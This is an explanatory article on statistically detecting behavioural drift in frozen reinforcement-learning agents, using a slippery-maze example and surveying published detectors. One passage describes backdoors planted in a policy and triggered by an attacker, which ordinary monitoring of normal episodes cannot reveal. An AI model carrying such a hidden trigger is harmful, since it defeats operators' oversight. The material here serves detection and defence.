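# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed reinforcement-learning agents without knowing whether the policy is optimal

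## Deployed agents and the ways their behaviour can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent observes its situation and acts, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Engineers use the method for games, robots, driving and industrial control. After training stops, the agent goes into service. If it later acts differently from how it did when its operators accepted it, the change is called behavioural drift and needs to be detected.

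### A maze with a slippery floor

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives on average for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

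Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, use a maze of five rows and five columns as an example. Each square is a state, written (row, column) and counted from 0 at the top left. The agent starts at (0,0), the goal is at (3,4), and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. For example, an agent at (1,1) that tries to go right lands on (1,2) with probability 0.8, and on (0,1) or (2,1) with probability 0.1 each. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, a rule that reproduces Lee and Shim's published values. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

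An episode is one run from start to goal, and its trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every move before the one that earned it. An agent that never slipped would need seven moves, for a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The rule can be fixed (always go right at (0,0)) or random (go right with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3). An optimal policy is one with the highest achievable expected return. Lee and Shim can calculate one because they know every probability in the maze. They give each square a provisional value V and then update all the values again and again with the Bellman equation:

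V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a square is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next square, assuming the agent takes the best available action. Once these values converge, the optimal policy is to take the best action in each square. Each cell below shows that action and the expected return from the square.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
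|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | → 0.46 (start) | → 0.52 | → 0.58 | ↓ 0.65 | ↓ 0.73 |
| Row 1 | → 0.51 | → 0.58 | → 0.65 | ↓ 0.74 | ↓ 0.84 |
| Row 2 | → 0.57 | → 0.65 | → 0.74 | → 0.85 | ↓ 0.96 |
| Row 3 | → 0.62 | → 0.71 | → 0.82 | → 0.95 | goal |
| Row 4 | → 0.59 | → 0.67 | → 0.76 | → 0.86 | ↑ 0.96 |

The arrows lead along the top row to (0,3), down to (2,3), right to (2,4) and down into the goal. The agent follows this route exactly only if none of its seven moves slips, which has a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Any monitoring method therefore has to allow for roughly four episodes in five leaving the route even when nothing is wrong.

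### After training ends

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) describes deployment as the phase in which a trained agent runs continuously and its operators have little or no freedom to change the policy. The paper gives the example of an autonomous car that starts to act suspiciously with a passenger inside. The operators can't begin a new round of trial and error at that point. They can take manual control, stop the car, or send the agent back for retraining later, but only if they first notice the problem. Training may take millions of episodes, while a change after deployment often needs to be detected within tens of episodes, and a critical failure before the current episode ends.

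The policy is usually frozen at this stage. This makes monitoring easier, because a fixed policy in a fixed environment forms a single random process whose trajectories follow one distribution. But freezing the policy does not protect the agent from changes in its environment. In the maze, the frozen agent keeps following its arrows even if they no longer lead anywhere useful. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a trained policy is not guaranteed to behave sensibly outside its training conditions. Their benchmark injects nine kinds of fault into a trained agent's runs and scores methods for detecting them.

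### Where a change can come from

Suppose the floor gets slipperier, so that a move succeeds with probability 0.6 and slips to each side with probability 0.2. The arrows stay the same, but the chance of a clean run falls from 21% to just under 3%. This is an example of altered transitions. Greenberg and Mannor alter transitions in simulated robots by changing gravity or mass. OOD-RL-Bench includes a sudden fault, like the change a new payload or different terrain would cause, and a gradual one that simulates wear such as stiffening joints. The gradual fault builds up over 200 steps, and the first of those steps look almost normal.

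Altered rewards, by contrast, do not change how an agent with a frozen policy behaves. If the reward for reaching the goal drops from 1 to 0.5, the agent follows the same paths with the same frequencies, and only the recorded rewards change. Lee and Shim compare sequences of visited squares and assume constant rewards, so their method could not detect this change. Greenberg and Mannor monitor the rewards themselves, and one of their test cases is a higher control cost, the penalty that a simulated robot receives for its own actions. Altered transitions and altered rewards together make up environment drift, which Lee and Shim call model drift.

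A faulty sensor changes what the agent observes but not the maze itself. Suppose the position sensor reads one column too far to the left, except in column 0, where it reads correctly. At (0,3) the agent receives the reading (0,2), so it keeps going right and turns down only at (0,4). At (2,4), directly above the goal, the reading is (2,3), where the arrow points right. The agent pushes against the outer wall until it slips into the goal, which has a one in ten chance of happening on each attempt. The log shows the agent at (2,3), trying to go right and staying put, much as it would if a wall had been added there.

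Nasvytis and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, formally distinguish these cases as sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the dynamics, and semantic anomalies, which change the transition function. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built four anomalies of each sort for every environment in their benchmark and averaged the reward over 1,000 trajectories. Rewards fell in the altered environments without collapsing, and changed dynamics tended to reduce them more than corrupted sensors did. Anomalies of other sizes might well reverse that ranking, since the researchers corrupted at most a fifth of the sensor features and used pilot tests to set the size of the physical changes.

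Actuators can also fail. If the steering jams on "right", an agent whose policy commands "down" at (0,3) slides to (0,4), where it keeps commanding "down" and pressing against the wall. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a stuck actuator and give their detectors only the commanded action, because ordinary deployment logs would record only that action. In the steering example, such a log would contain the command "down" at (0,3) followed by the square (0,4), which is equally consistent with a jammed actuator and a floor that now carries the agent sideways.

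The last possibility is a policy change, in which the agent picks its actions with different probabilities in the same states. A software update could, for example, turn the arrow at the start from right to down and leave the others alone. The agent would then normally travel along the second row instead of the first, so nearly every path would look different. But the expected return would drop by only about 0.01, because the square below the start is worth 0.51 and the square to the right of the start is worth 0.52. An operator who watched only the average return would have a hard time seeing this change.

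Continued learning has the same effect in smaller steps. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, a 2026 paper on running AI agents in production, observes that agents which keep learning from their environment change in ways that are hard to predict. Tampering can also change an agent's behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) addresses backdoors, which are responses that an attacker plants in a policy and later activates with a trigger. An active backdoor shifts the policy's action probabilities. On ordinary inputs the policy is indistinguishable from a clean one, so observing any number of normal episodes in the maze would not reveal the backdoor.

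### Cause and symptom

The literature uses "drift" for both the cause and the symptom, sometimes within one paper. Lee and Shim define model drift as a change in the environment, then describe their statistical tests as detecting behavioural drift, which is the effect on the agent's paths. Two other papers use the word for symptoms. In *BehaviorGuard*, behavioural drift is a deviation of the agent's actions from their normal statistics. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), drift begins at the step after which the agent's run no longer matches any acceptable way of doing the task. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* reserves behavioural drift for changes that grow out of the agent's ongoing interaction, so its definition includes a cause. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the word for worsening behaviour in groups of language-model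 agents whose parameters have not been updated. The suspected cause is the context that the agents accumulate.

It is clearer to use "behavioural drift" only for the symptom, which is a change in the distribution of an agent's trajectories relative to reference data. Reference data are episodes recorded under conditions the operator had accepted. Drift in this sense does not imply that the agent is doing worse, or that anyone knows why it changed.

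The separation matters because the environment can change without visibly affecting behaviour, and behaviour can drift when the environment has stayed the same. Suppose the floor gives way at (4,0), in the bottom left corner. An agent that follows the arrows reaches that square only through a run of downward slips in the first column, about once in 9,000 episodes, so its trajectories look the same for months after the change. The agent with the new first arrow, however, shows strong behavioural drift even though none of the maze's probabilities have changed.

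### Telling a change from bad luck

A healthy agent strays from its route four times in five, so one odd episode is very little evidence of change. An operator can use a hypothesis test to judge a larger batch. The test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose none of 20 new episodes is a clean run. In the original maze the chance of that is 0.79²⁰, so the p-value is about 0.009. This is not the probability that the maze is unchanged, which would also depend on how often mazes change. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, often 5% or 1%, the operator rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm.

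A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. Greenberg and Mannor call a test optimal if no other test with an equally low probability of false alarm has more power. The two have to be judged together because, in the maze, a rule that detects the change more often also raises more false alarms. If the operator raises an alarm only when none of the 20 episodes is clean, the probability of a false alarm is 0.9%, and the power against the slipperier floor (0.6 instead of 0.8) is 57%. If the operator also raises an alarm when exactly one episode is clean, the power rises to 89% and the probability of a false alarm to 5.7%. Against a small change, from 0.8 to 0.78, this looser rule has a power of only 11%.

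More episodes would help, but they would also lengthen the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the change to the alarm. Repeating the test every day creates more chances for a false alarm, so a false alarm rate is meaningful only for a stated period, such as 5% per 50 episodes.

### An agent of unknown quality

Lee and Shim could work out the optimal policy for the maze because they had specified all the transition probabilities themselves. The operator of a robot or a car does not have these probabilities, and the policy is typically a neural network whose training stopped once the scores looked good enough. The agent in OOD-RL-Bench, which lands a simulated spacecraft, is a typical case. Its training ended under an early-stopping rule, with an average return of about 230 over 30 episodes. That agent has solved the task by the usual standard, but nobody has shown that its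 policy is optimal.

Lee and Shim face the same limit when they move from the maze to CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A trained network chooses the actions and no optimal path is available, so they compare episodes with one another instead. They write that even in the maze they assume an optimal policy only "for clarity of exposition". Greenberg and Mannor require a fixed policy but say it need not be optimal.

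## Why the reference policy need not be optimal

A monitor compares an agent's recent trajectories with its reference data. A fixed policy and a fixed environment determine the distribution of those trajectories, whether or not the policy is optimal. The comparison therefore does not depend on how much reward a better agent would have earned.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Unlike a Markov decision process, it has no actions. Fixing the policy turns a decision process into a chain, because the policy supplies the probability of each action and the environment supplies the probability of each result. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

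P^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose an agent at the start of the maze, (0,0), goes right with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. Going right leads to (0,1) with probability 0.8 and to (1,0) with probability 0.1. Going down leads to (1,0) with probability 0.8 and to (0,1) with probability 0.1. Either way, the agent slips into the wall and stays where it is with probability 0.1. It therefore reaches (0,1) with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, reaches (1,0) with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, and stays with probability 0.10. Repeating this calculation for every other square gives the complete chain. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so the chain determines how often each path occurs.

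Lee and Shim make this reduction both for policies that always pick the same action in a given state and for policies that choose at random. They average the rewards in the same way, as R^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a). After that, the rewards only label the states and don't affect where the agent goes next.

The formula for the chain averages over actions, so it works for any policy, good or bad. The Bellman equation, which Lee and Shim use to find the optimal policy, instead takes the maximum over actions.

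If we reverse the sign of every reward in the maze, so that reaching the goal earns −1 instead of 1, the policy that had the highest expected return now has the lowest. But a frozen agent does not use rewards to choose actions, so its paths have the same probabilities as before. A monitor that uses only states and actions therefore has the same false alarm rate and the same power whether the rewards make the policy the best possible or the worst.

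The reference policy need not be optimal, but it must stay fixed. If the agent keeps learning, π changes and there is no single chain to compare with. If the policy has a memory, the next square depends on more than the present one. Greenberg and Mannor avoid this second problem by not assuming a Markov chain. They treat the rewards from one episode as a list of numbers and assume only that separate episodes are independent and follow the same distribution. Within an episode, the rewards may depend on each other in any way. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they found correlations that lasted for hundreds of time steps. Their monitor still requires a fixed policy, but no knowledge of how the agent chooses its actions.

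### Testing for sameness

The null hypothesis of a drift test is that the new trajectories come from the same chain as the reference data. In *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) study this problem for an observer who knows a reference chain and sees one long sequence of states from an unknown chain. The observer has to decide whether the two chains are identical or differ by more than some amount ε.

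The distance between the two chains at a given state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities. The distance between the chains overall is the largest of these values across all states. For example, an agent that always chooses right at (0,0) has next-square probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, while the agent that mixes right and down has 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10. The distance at that square is therefore (0.21 + 0.21 + 0) / 2 = 0.21.

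The test has two stages. The observer first counts the visits to each state and rejects the null hypothesis if any count differs from its expected value by more than half. Then, for each state, the observer compares the frequencies of the states that came directly after it with the reference probabilities, and rejects the null hypothesis if any state fails this comparison.

Wolfer and Kontorovich also calculate how many observations this takes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is

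(1 / r) × max(√d / ε², t)

where d is the number of states, r is the share of time that the reference chain spends in its rarest state, and t is the number of steps after which the starting point hardly matters any more. Rewards do not appear anywhere. The quality of the reference policy can affect the test only indirectly, through the places the agent visits and how often it visits them.

The formula also explains why practical monitors rarely test the whole chain. The maze becomes a single long chain if the agent returns to the start after each episode. The agent visits square (4,0) least often, about once in 9,000 episodes, so testing every square would take many times that number of episodes. Monitors usually compare something coarser, such as how often the agent takes each route.

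Greenberg and Mannor test the null hypothesis that an agent's new rewards have the same mean at each time step, and the same covariance between time steps, as the rewards in the reference data. The alternative is that the means have fallen. The reference policy need not be optimal, because any agent's rewards have a mean and a covariance, even if it earns only half of what is possible. Greenberg and Mannor also prove that one of their tests has optimal statistical power when the rewards follow a normal distribution, and the proof makes no assumption about how good the policy is.

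### An agent with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route or a short one. It took the long route in 180 of 200 reference episodes and in 120 of 200 new ones, so the share fell from 90% to 60%. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the share would be the pooled one, 300 out of 400, or 75%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would then be

√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

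The observed difference of 0.30 is about 6.9 standard errors (z ≈ 6.9). If nothing had changed, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction would be about four in a trillion.

This calculation used only the route counts. The table adds three made-up sets of returns for the two routes.

| | Return, long route | Return, short route | Average before | Average after | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
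| Long route is better | 10 | 6 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Routes are equal | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Long route is worse | 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

In the last row, the reference policy picks the worse route nine times out of ten, and the alarm goes off even though the change is an improvement. An alarm from such a test means that the behaviour has changed, and the operator has to find out separately whether the change does any harm.

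An operator who wants alarms only for harmful changes can test whether the average return has fallen. This would give an alarm in the first row and none in the other two. The test still compares the new average with the old one, 9.6, rather than with the best possible average, 10. Greenberg and Mannor designed their tests to detect such a decline. They add that the tests can easily be modified to detect any change, since an improvement may also be a sign that the agent needs more training.

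### What the optimal path is for in the maze

Lee and Shim write that an optimal policy is "not strictly required" for detecting drift, yet they use one throughout their maze experiment. Their optimal path is the seven-move route the agent takes when no move slips.

The test uses edit distances to measure how far each recorded episode is from this path. An edit distance can be, for example, the number of squares one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one path into the other. The test then compares the distances for 1,000 episodes from the original maze with those for episodes from an altered maze.

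The episodes from the original maze are the reference data, and the optimal path is only a fixed path from which to measure the distance of each episode in both groups. It is convenient because anyone with the same maze can calculate the same path, and because each episode is compared with one path instead of with every other episode. Any other fixed path would also give valid results, in the sense that the two groups would have the same distribution of distances if nothing had changed.

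Some paths would make the test less powerful, however. In the policy change from the previous section, the agent goes down instead of right at the start, and its usual route moves from the first row to the second. A clean run along the second row is three replacements away from the optimal path, so the change would be easy to see. But if the comparison path went right once, down twice, right three times and down once, clean runs along the first and second rows would both be three replacements away from it, so distance would not distinguish them. The comparison path should be one that the agent often follows. The optimal path meets this condition in the maze because the agent's policy is optimal. For an agent with a different policy, a frequently recorded path would serve the same purpose.

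Assuming optimality also requires detailed knowledge of the environment, because calculating the optimal path takes the probability of every result of every action, along with the rewards. Lee and Shim present their method as one that works without rewards and "does not rely on environment modeling", but this is true only of the comparison of episodes. An operator who had all those probabilities could check new transitions against them directly, and would have less need for edit distances.

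A further difficulty, which Lee and Shim mention in general terms, is that a policy that is optimal in one environment may stop being optimal when the environment changes. Suppose a wall appears between (0,1) and (0,2), blocking the old optimal path. An agent with a frozen policy that reaches (0,1) keeps pushing against the wall until it slips down into the second row, which takes ten attempts on average. Its distance from the old path grows sharply, so the monitor detects the change even though that path is no longer optimal. Recalculating the optimal path for the new maze would be a mistake, because the old and new episodes would then be compared with different paths.

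One of Lee and Shim's own experiments suggests that drift can be detected with a reference policy that is far from optimal. They repeated the maze test with an agent that chose its actions at random, with higher probabilities for actions of higher value, and four of the ten distance and similarity measures still detected every level of drift. The choices become more random as a setting called the temperature increases. At a temperature of 1, which they use in an example, their published values imply that an agent at (1,1) would go right or down with a probability of about 26% each, and up or left with a probability of about 24% each. If the experiment used the same temperature, its reference policy was close to random.

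In CartPole, Lee and Shim use recorded episodes instead of the optimal path. They compare episodes within each of two groups, then between the groups, which is closer to what an operator could do with a real agent. But they train a new network for each value of gravity or pole length, so the policy changes along with the environment. Either change could cause a difference between the groups, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the maze for monitoring a frozen agent.

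### An optimal policy can make a change harder to detect

The state-action pairs an agent visits determine what a monitor can learn from it. *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) examines when an observer can tell two possible environments apart. This depends on informative state-action pairs, which are those to which the two environments respond differently. If an agent stops encountering such pairs, its later path is equally likely under both environments, so more data of the same kind would not help.

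Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, measure how informative a policy is. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities before the change, P₀, and after it, P₁. For each move after the change, they take the logarithm of P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a). The long-run average of these logarithms is the information number of the policy, I_π. If the observer allows one false alarm in η steps on average, and η is large, the shortest achievable detection delay is roughly

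log η / I_π

For example, suppose the floor of the maze gets slipperier and the probability of a successful move falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Away from the walls, each move gives 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.10. With one false alarm allowed in 10,000 moves, the delay would be about 88 moves. If only the bottom row gets slipperier, the information number is close to zero for an agent that follows the arrows, because it almost never goes there, and the delay is very long. The detector would catch the change quickly if the agent took a worse route along the bottom row.

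Banerjee and colleagues find the same effect in a simulated warehouse, where the agent decides how much stock to order and the pattern of customer demand changes at some point. With a capacity of 20 units, the policy with the lowest expected cost has an information number of 2.56, while the highest possible number is 8.45. Detecting the change would therefore take about 3.3 times as long under the lowest-cost policy as under the policy with the highest number, at least when the limit on false alarms is strict.

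A likely reason is that a low-cost policy keeps little stock. If there are five units on the shelf, demand for either seven or fifteen leaves it empty, and the stock record does not show which occurred. The results fit this explanation. When the researchers tripled the penalty for unmet demand, which makes a larger stock worthwhile, the information number of the optimal policy rose to 3.24. With the same high penalty and a capacity of 10 units, it was 1.61 out of a possible 1.72, so an optimal policy can also be almost as informative as possible. An operator therefore cannot infer how informative a policy is from whether it is optimal, or vice versa.

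### Questions that do require the optimum

Questions about the best achievable return, such as how much reward an agent loses, do require an optimal policy. Regret measures this loss as the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2022) uses regret to judge a controller that monitors its environment and switches policies when it detects a change. It compares this controller with one that can see when the environment changes and always uses the optimal policy for the current environment.

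Banerjee and colleagues make a similar comparison in the warehouse. An agent that knew when the change happened and switched between optimal policies would have a total cost of 4,057, with later costs counting for less. An agent that used the old optimal policy until a monitor raised an alarm had a total cost of 4,980, a regret of 923. They reduced the regret to 522 by letting the agent switch temporarily to the most informative policy whenever the evidence for a change became moderately strong, an option that the operator of a frozen agent does not have.

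Regret can rise without any behavioural drift. Suppose a second goal opens at (4,0), straight down from the start, raising the best achievable return from 0.46 to about 0.63. The frozen agent keeps going right and almost never reaches the new goal, so its trajectories and rewards look the same as before. A monitor for behavioural drift would have nothing to detect, although the agent's return per episode is now about 0.17 below the best achievable.

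Another such question is whether the best policy has changed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) developed a test for this in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their null hypothesis is that the optimal Q-function, Q(s, a), stays the same over time. This function is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the function stays the same, so does the best action in each state.

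Li and colleagues apply the test to a study of medical interns in the United States, in which an app decides when to send prompts that encourage physical activity. The reward is the number of steps an intern takes. Interns may get used to the prompts or tired of them, so a rule that worked early in the year may stop working. They estimate that accounting for such changes would add about 100 steps per day for each intern in some medical specialties.

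In this kind of test, the policy that produced the data can vary over time and need not be optimal, but the null hypothesis is very different from that of a drift test. If a software update makes the delivery robot start taking the short route while the building stays the same, the robot's behaviour has drifted but the optimal Q-function has not changed. A drift test should then raise an alarm, and the test by Li and colleagues should not.

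### OIL-AD and its assumption of good behaviour

Some detectors use the idea of optimal behaviour to decide what counts as normal. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, look for anomalies such as a taxi driver's detour, and they learn what is normal from recorded states and actions without access to rewards. They train a neural network to imitate the normal trajectories. For each state the network produces a score for every action, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

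π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)) / Σ exp(q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Wang and colleagues treat the scores q as Q-values. The average of the scores, weighted by the probabilities, serves as the value of the state. In the second half of the training they also adjust the network so that these values tend to rise over the course of a normal trajectory.

The detector then calculates two features for a window of recent steps:

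- Action optimality is based on the gap between the scores of the actions taken and the highest available scores. It is zero if the agent always took the action with the highest score, and otherwise negative.
- Sequential association is the rank correlation between the state values and time. It is 1 if the values rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step.

On a clean run through the maze, the values rise at every step from the start to the square above the goal (0.46, 0.52, 0.58, 0.65, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.96), so the sequential association is 1. An outlier-detection algorithm draws a boundary around the pairs of features from normal trajectories, and the detector flags any new window whose features fall outside it.

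A poor reference policy can weaken action optimality only if it is also inconsistent. The network learns by imitation, so it gives the highest score to the most common action, whether or not that action earns the most reward. Under the softmax formula, the gap between two actions' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the robot normally takes the long route 90% of the time, the short route scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, lower, even if it is the better route. At 55%, the gap is only about 0.2, so a complete switch to the short route would be much harder to see. These figures leave out the other training terms, which would change the scores somewhat.

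Action optimality also detects only drift away from optimal behaviour. If the robot went from taking the long route in 180 of 200 episodes to taking it in all 200, the gap would shrink to zero and the robot would look more normal. Comparing the counts would give a z of about 4.6 and raise an alarm.

Sequential association relies on a theorem that state values never fall along a trajectory that follows the optimal policy. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and a condition on the rewards, which holds, for example, when every step gives the same negative reward until the agent reaches its goal. But the algebra in the proof never uses the assumption that the policy is optimal. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. If an agent takes a needlessly long route of twelve moves, the state value is −7.2 at the start, −6.9 after one move and −1 before the last move. The values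 rise at every step, as they would on the shortest route.

Drift is harder to detect when the reference agent does not make steady progress. An agent that chooses actions partly at random may turn back, wander in circles or fail to reach the goal. Its state values then rise and fall even in normal episodes. The boundary has to be wide enough to include these episodes, so a real detour may fall inside it as well.

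The experiments by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this account but do not test it directly. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the normal trajectories came from a well-trained agent with an average return of 281, and the anomalies came from weaker agents with an average of 57. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected, was 99.8%. On records of ships in the Bass Strait, to which the researchers added artificial detours, the score was only 39.6%, although the best competing method reached just 31.3%. They attribute the weak result to the variety of destinations, speeds and routes in normal traffic. Nothing indicates that the ships were steering badly, so inconsistent behaviour seems to be a bigger problem for the detector than poor behaviour.

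Wang and colleagues also checked the learned values against estimates of the true ones in a simulated taxi task. The rank correlation was 0.997 for expert agents and 0.708 for agents that took several random actions. The network was trained on expert trajectories in both cases, so this does not show what it would learn from a mediocre agent. None of the experiments used a poor agent as the reference and a better one as the anomaly. An operator with a mediocre agent could calculate both features on reference episodes held out from training. If the features vary widely from one normal episode to the next, a test that only compares new behaviour with old would be safer.

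## Recording the reference

A test that compares new behaviour with old needs a record of the old behaviour. The record can be a single path, a set of episodes, a copy of the frozen policy, or a model fitted to recorded data. The choice affects what the operator must provide and limits which changes a monitor can later detect.

### Four kinds of reference

| Reference | What it requires | What it permits | Main limitation |
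|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | A route the agent often takes | Measuring each new episode's distance from the route | Does not show how much normal episodes vary |
| Recorded episodes | Storage and a period of accepted operation | Any comparison, including one devised later | Covers only what happened during the recording |
| Copy of the policy | Access to the policy and its inputs | Checking actions for any input, even a new one | Contains nothing about the environment |
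| Fitted model | Recorded data and training | Scoring single steps without keeping the data | Misses changes that the model does not represent |

Lee and Shim use a single path in the maze, but they still need recorded episodes to measure how far healthy episodes stray from it. A single path would be of little use in CartPole. Even with gravity held constant, two episodes differed by about 400 insertions, deletions and replacements on average, so no one episode could represent the others well.

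Recorded episodes are the most flexible reference because an operator can compute any drift score from them, and can draw random batches to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

A copy of the policy gives the probability of each action for any input, so a monitor can check whether the running agent still chooses its actions with those probabilities. *BehaviorGuard* summarises such probabilities by their mean and standard deviation for each action in normal operation. The copy has to come from the accepted version, because a copy made after tampering would match the tampered agent. It also can't reveal environment drift on its own, because a frozen agent responds to each input the same way even when the floor gets slipperier.

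A fitted model can imitate the policy, as in OIL-AD, or predict the next state from the current state and action. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) fit a model to what a robot arm normally sees. They run the trained policy under normal conditions, train a neural network to turn the camera images into lists of features, and store the features. A new image counts as anomalous if its features are too far from the nearest stored ones. The method works however the policy was trained. They tested it on two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and the other Octo, a general-purpose robot model.

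*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a detector with a much simpler reference model, made up of only the means and covariances of the agent's inputs. The detector flags points that lie farther from the mean than 99% of normally distributed data would. Real data often have more extreme values than normally distributed data, so the detector compares the share of flagged points in the new data with the share in the reference data.

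*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) surveys methods for detecting changes in data streams and warns against relying on a model's error alone. A change may affect a feature the model never needed to learn, and then the error stays the same.

### Conditions that replace optimality

The operator has to know the conditions under which the reference was recorded, but the reference policy need not be optimal. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change separately: the starting states, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the transitions and the rewards. A change in any of them can make new episodes differ from the reference.

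Wibowo and colleagues point out that lower numerical precision, pruning (removing parts of a network) or different hardware can change an agent's actions even without retraining. The operator should therefore record which version of the policy was running and on what hardware.

The exploration setting must also be the same in the reference as in service. During training, many agents pick a random action some of the time to try out alternatives. Suppose the maze agent does this on 10% of its moves, choosing evenly among the four directions. The chance of landing on the next square of its usual route falls from 0.8 to 0.745 per move, and the chance of a clean run falls from 21% to about 13%. If the operator uses training logs as the reference and then turns exploration off for service, the share of clean runs will rise by more than half, even though the maze and the learned values have not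 changed.

Starting states can have an even larger effect. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section can start from dock A or dock B, and its work has shifted from A to B.

| | Reference episodes | Long route | New episodes | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock A | 180 | 171 (95%) | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Dock B | 20 | 9 (45%) | 140 | 63 (45%) |
| Total | 200 | 180 (90%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |

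The robot behaves as before from each dock, but a test on the totals again gives z ≈ 6.9. The alarm correctly reflects a change in the distribution of trajectories, but it would send the operator looking for a fault that does not exist. The operator can avoid this by comparing the episodes from each dock separately or by adjusting the reference to the new mix, which gives an expected share of 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%. However, 20 reference episodes from dock B are too few for a precise comparison, since the standard error of the 45% is 11 percentage points.

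The recording also has to cover ordinary variation, such as quiet and busy hours. Hinder and colleagues note that old conditions often return, for example with the seasons. If the operator records the reference only in summer, the first winter may look like drift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one square at every step, so the agent's surroundings keep changing under a fixed rule. A recording of only a few steps could miss most of the obstacles' normal positions.

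Finally, the recording must not contain an undetected fault. If the maze agent's position sensor was already reading one column too far left, the monitor will treat that as normal and raise an alarm when someone repairs the sensor. An operator can test whether the first and second halves of the recording differ. This can reveal a fault that began partway through, but detecting one that was present from the start requires separate evidence, such as a sensor calibration.

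Even a few faulty episodes in the reference can make the alarm threshold too high if it depends on the most extreme scores. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, and 2% of the reference episodes contain a fault that produces very high scores. The threshold will then lie among the faulty episodes, and the monitor may miss the same fault later.

### How many episodes

Greenberg and Mannor recorded 3,000 reference episodes for Pendulum, in which the agent keeps a pole upright; 5,000 for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure; and 10,000 for HalfCheetah. The error of an estimate from N episodes falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. For the delivery robot's 90% share, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points with 100 episodes, 1.7 with 300 and 0.3 with 10,000.

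The researchers repeated some of their HalfCheetah tests with smaller references. With 100 episodes, some of the weights their test gives to different parts of an episode were still noisy. With 300, they could set the false alarm rate reliably, and with 3,000 the results were almost the same as with 10,000. The test's power was similar at every reference size for both changes they tried, a 30% higher control cost and 10% lower gravity.

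Power probably depended so little on the size of the reference because the new batch was small. The standard error of a difference depends on both 1/N and 1/n, where N is the number of reference episodes and n is the number of new ones. If the delivery robot has completed 50 new episodes, increasing the reference from 300 to 10,000 episodes reduces the standard error only from 4.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

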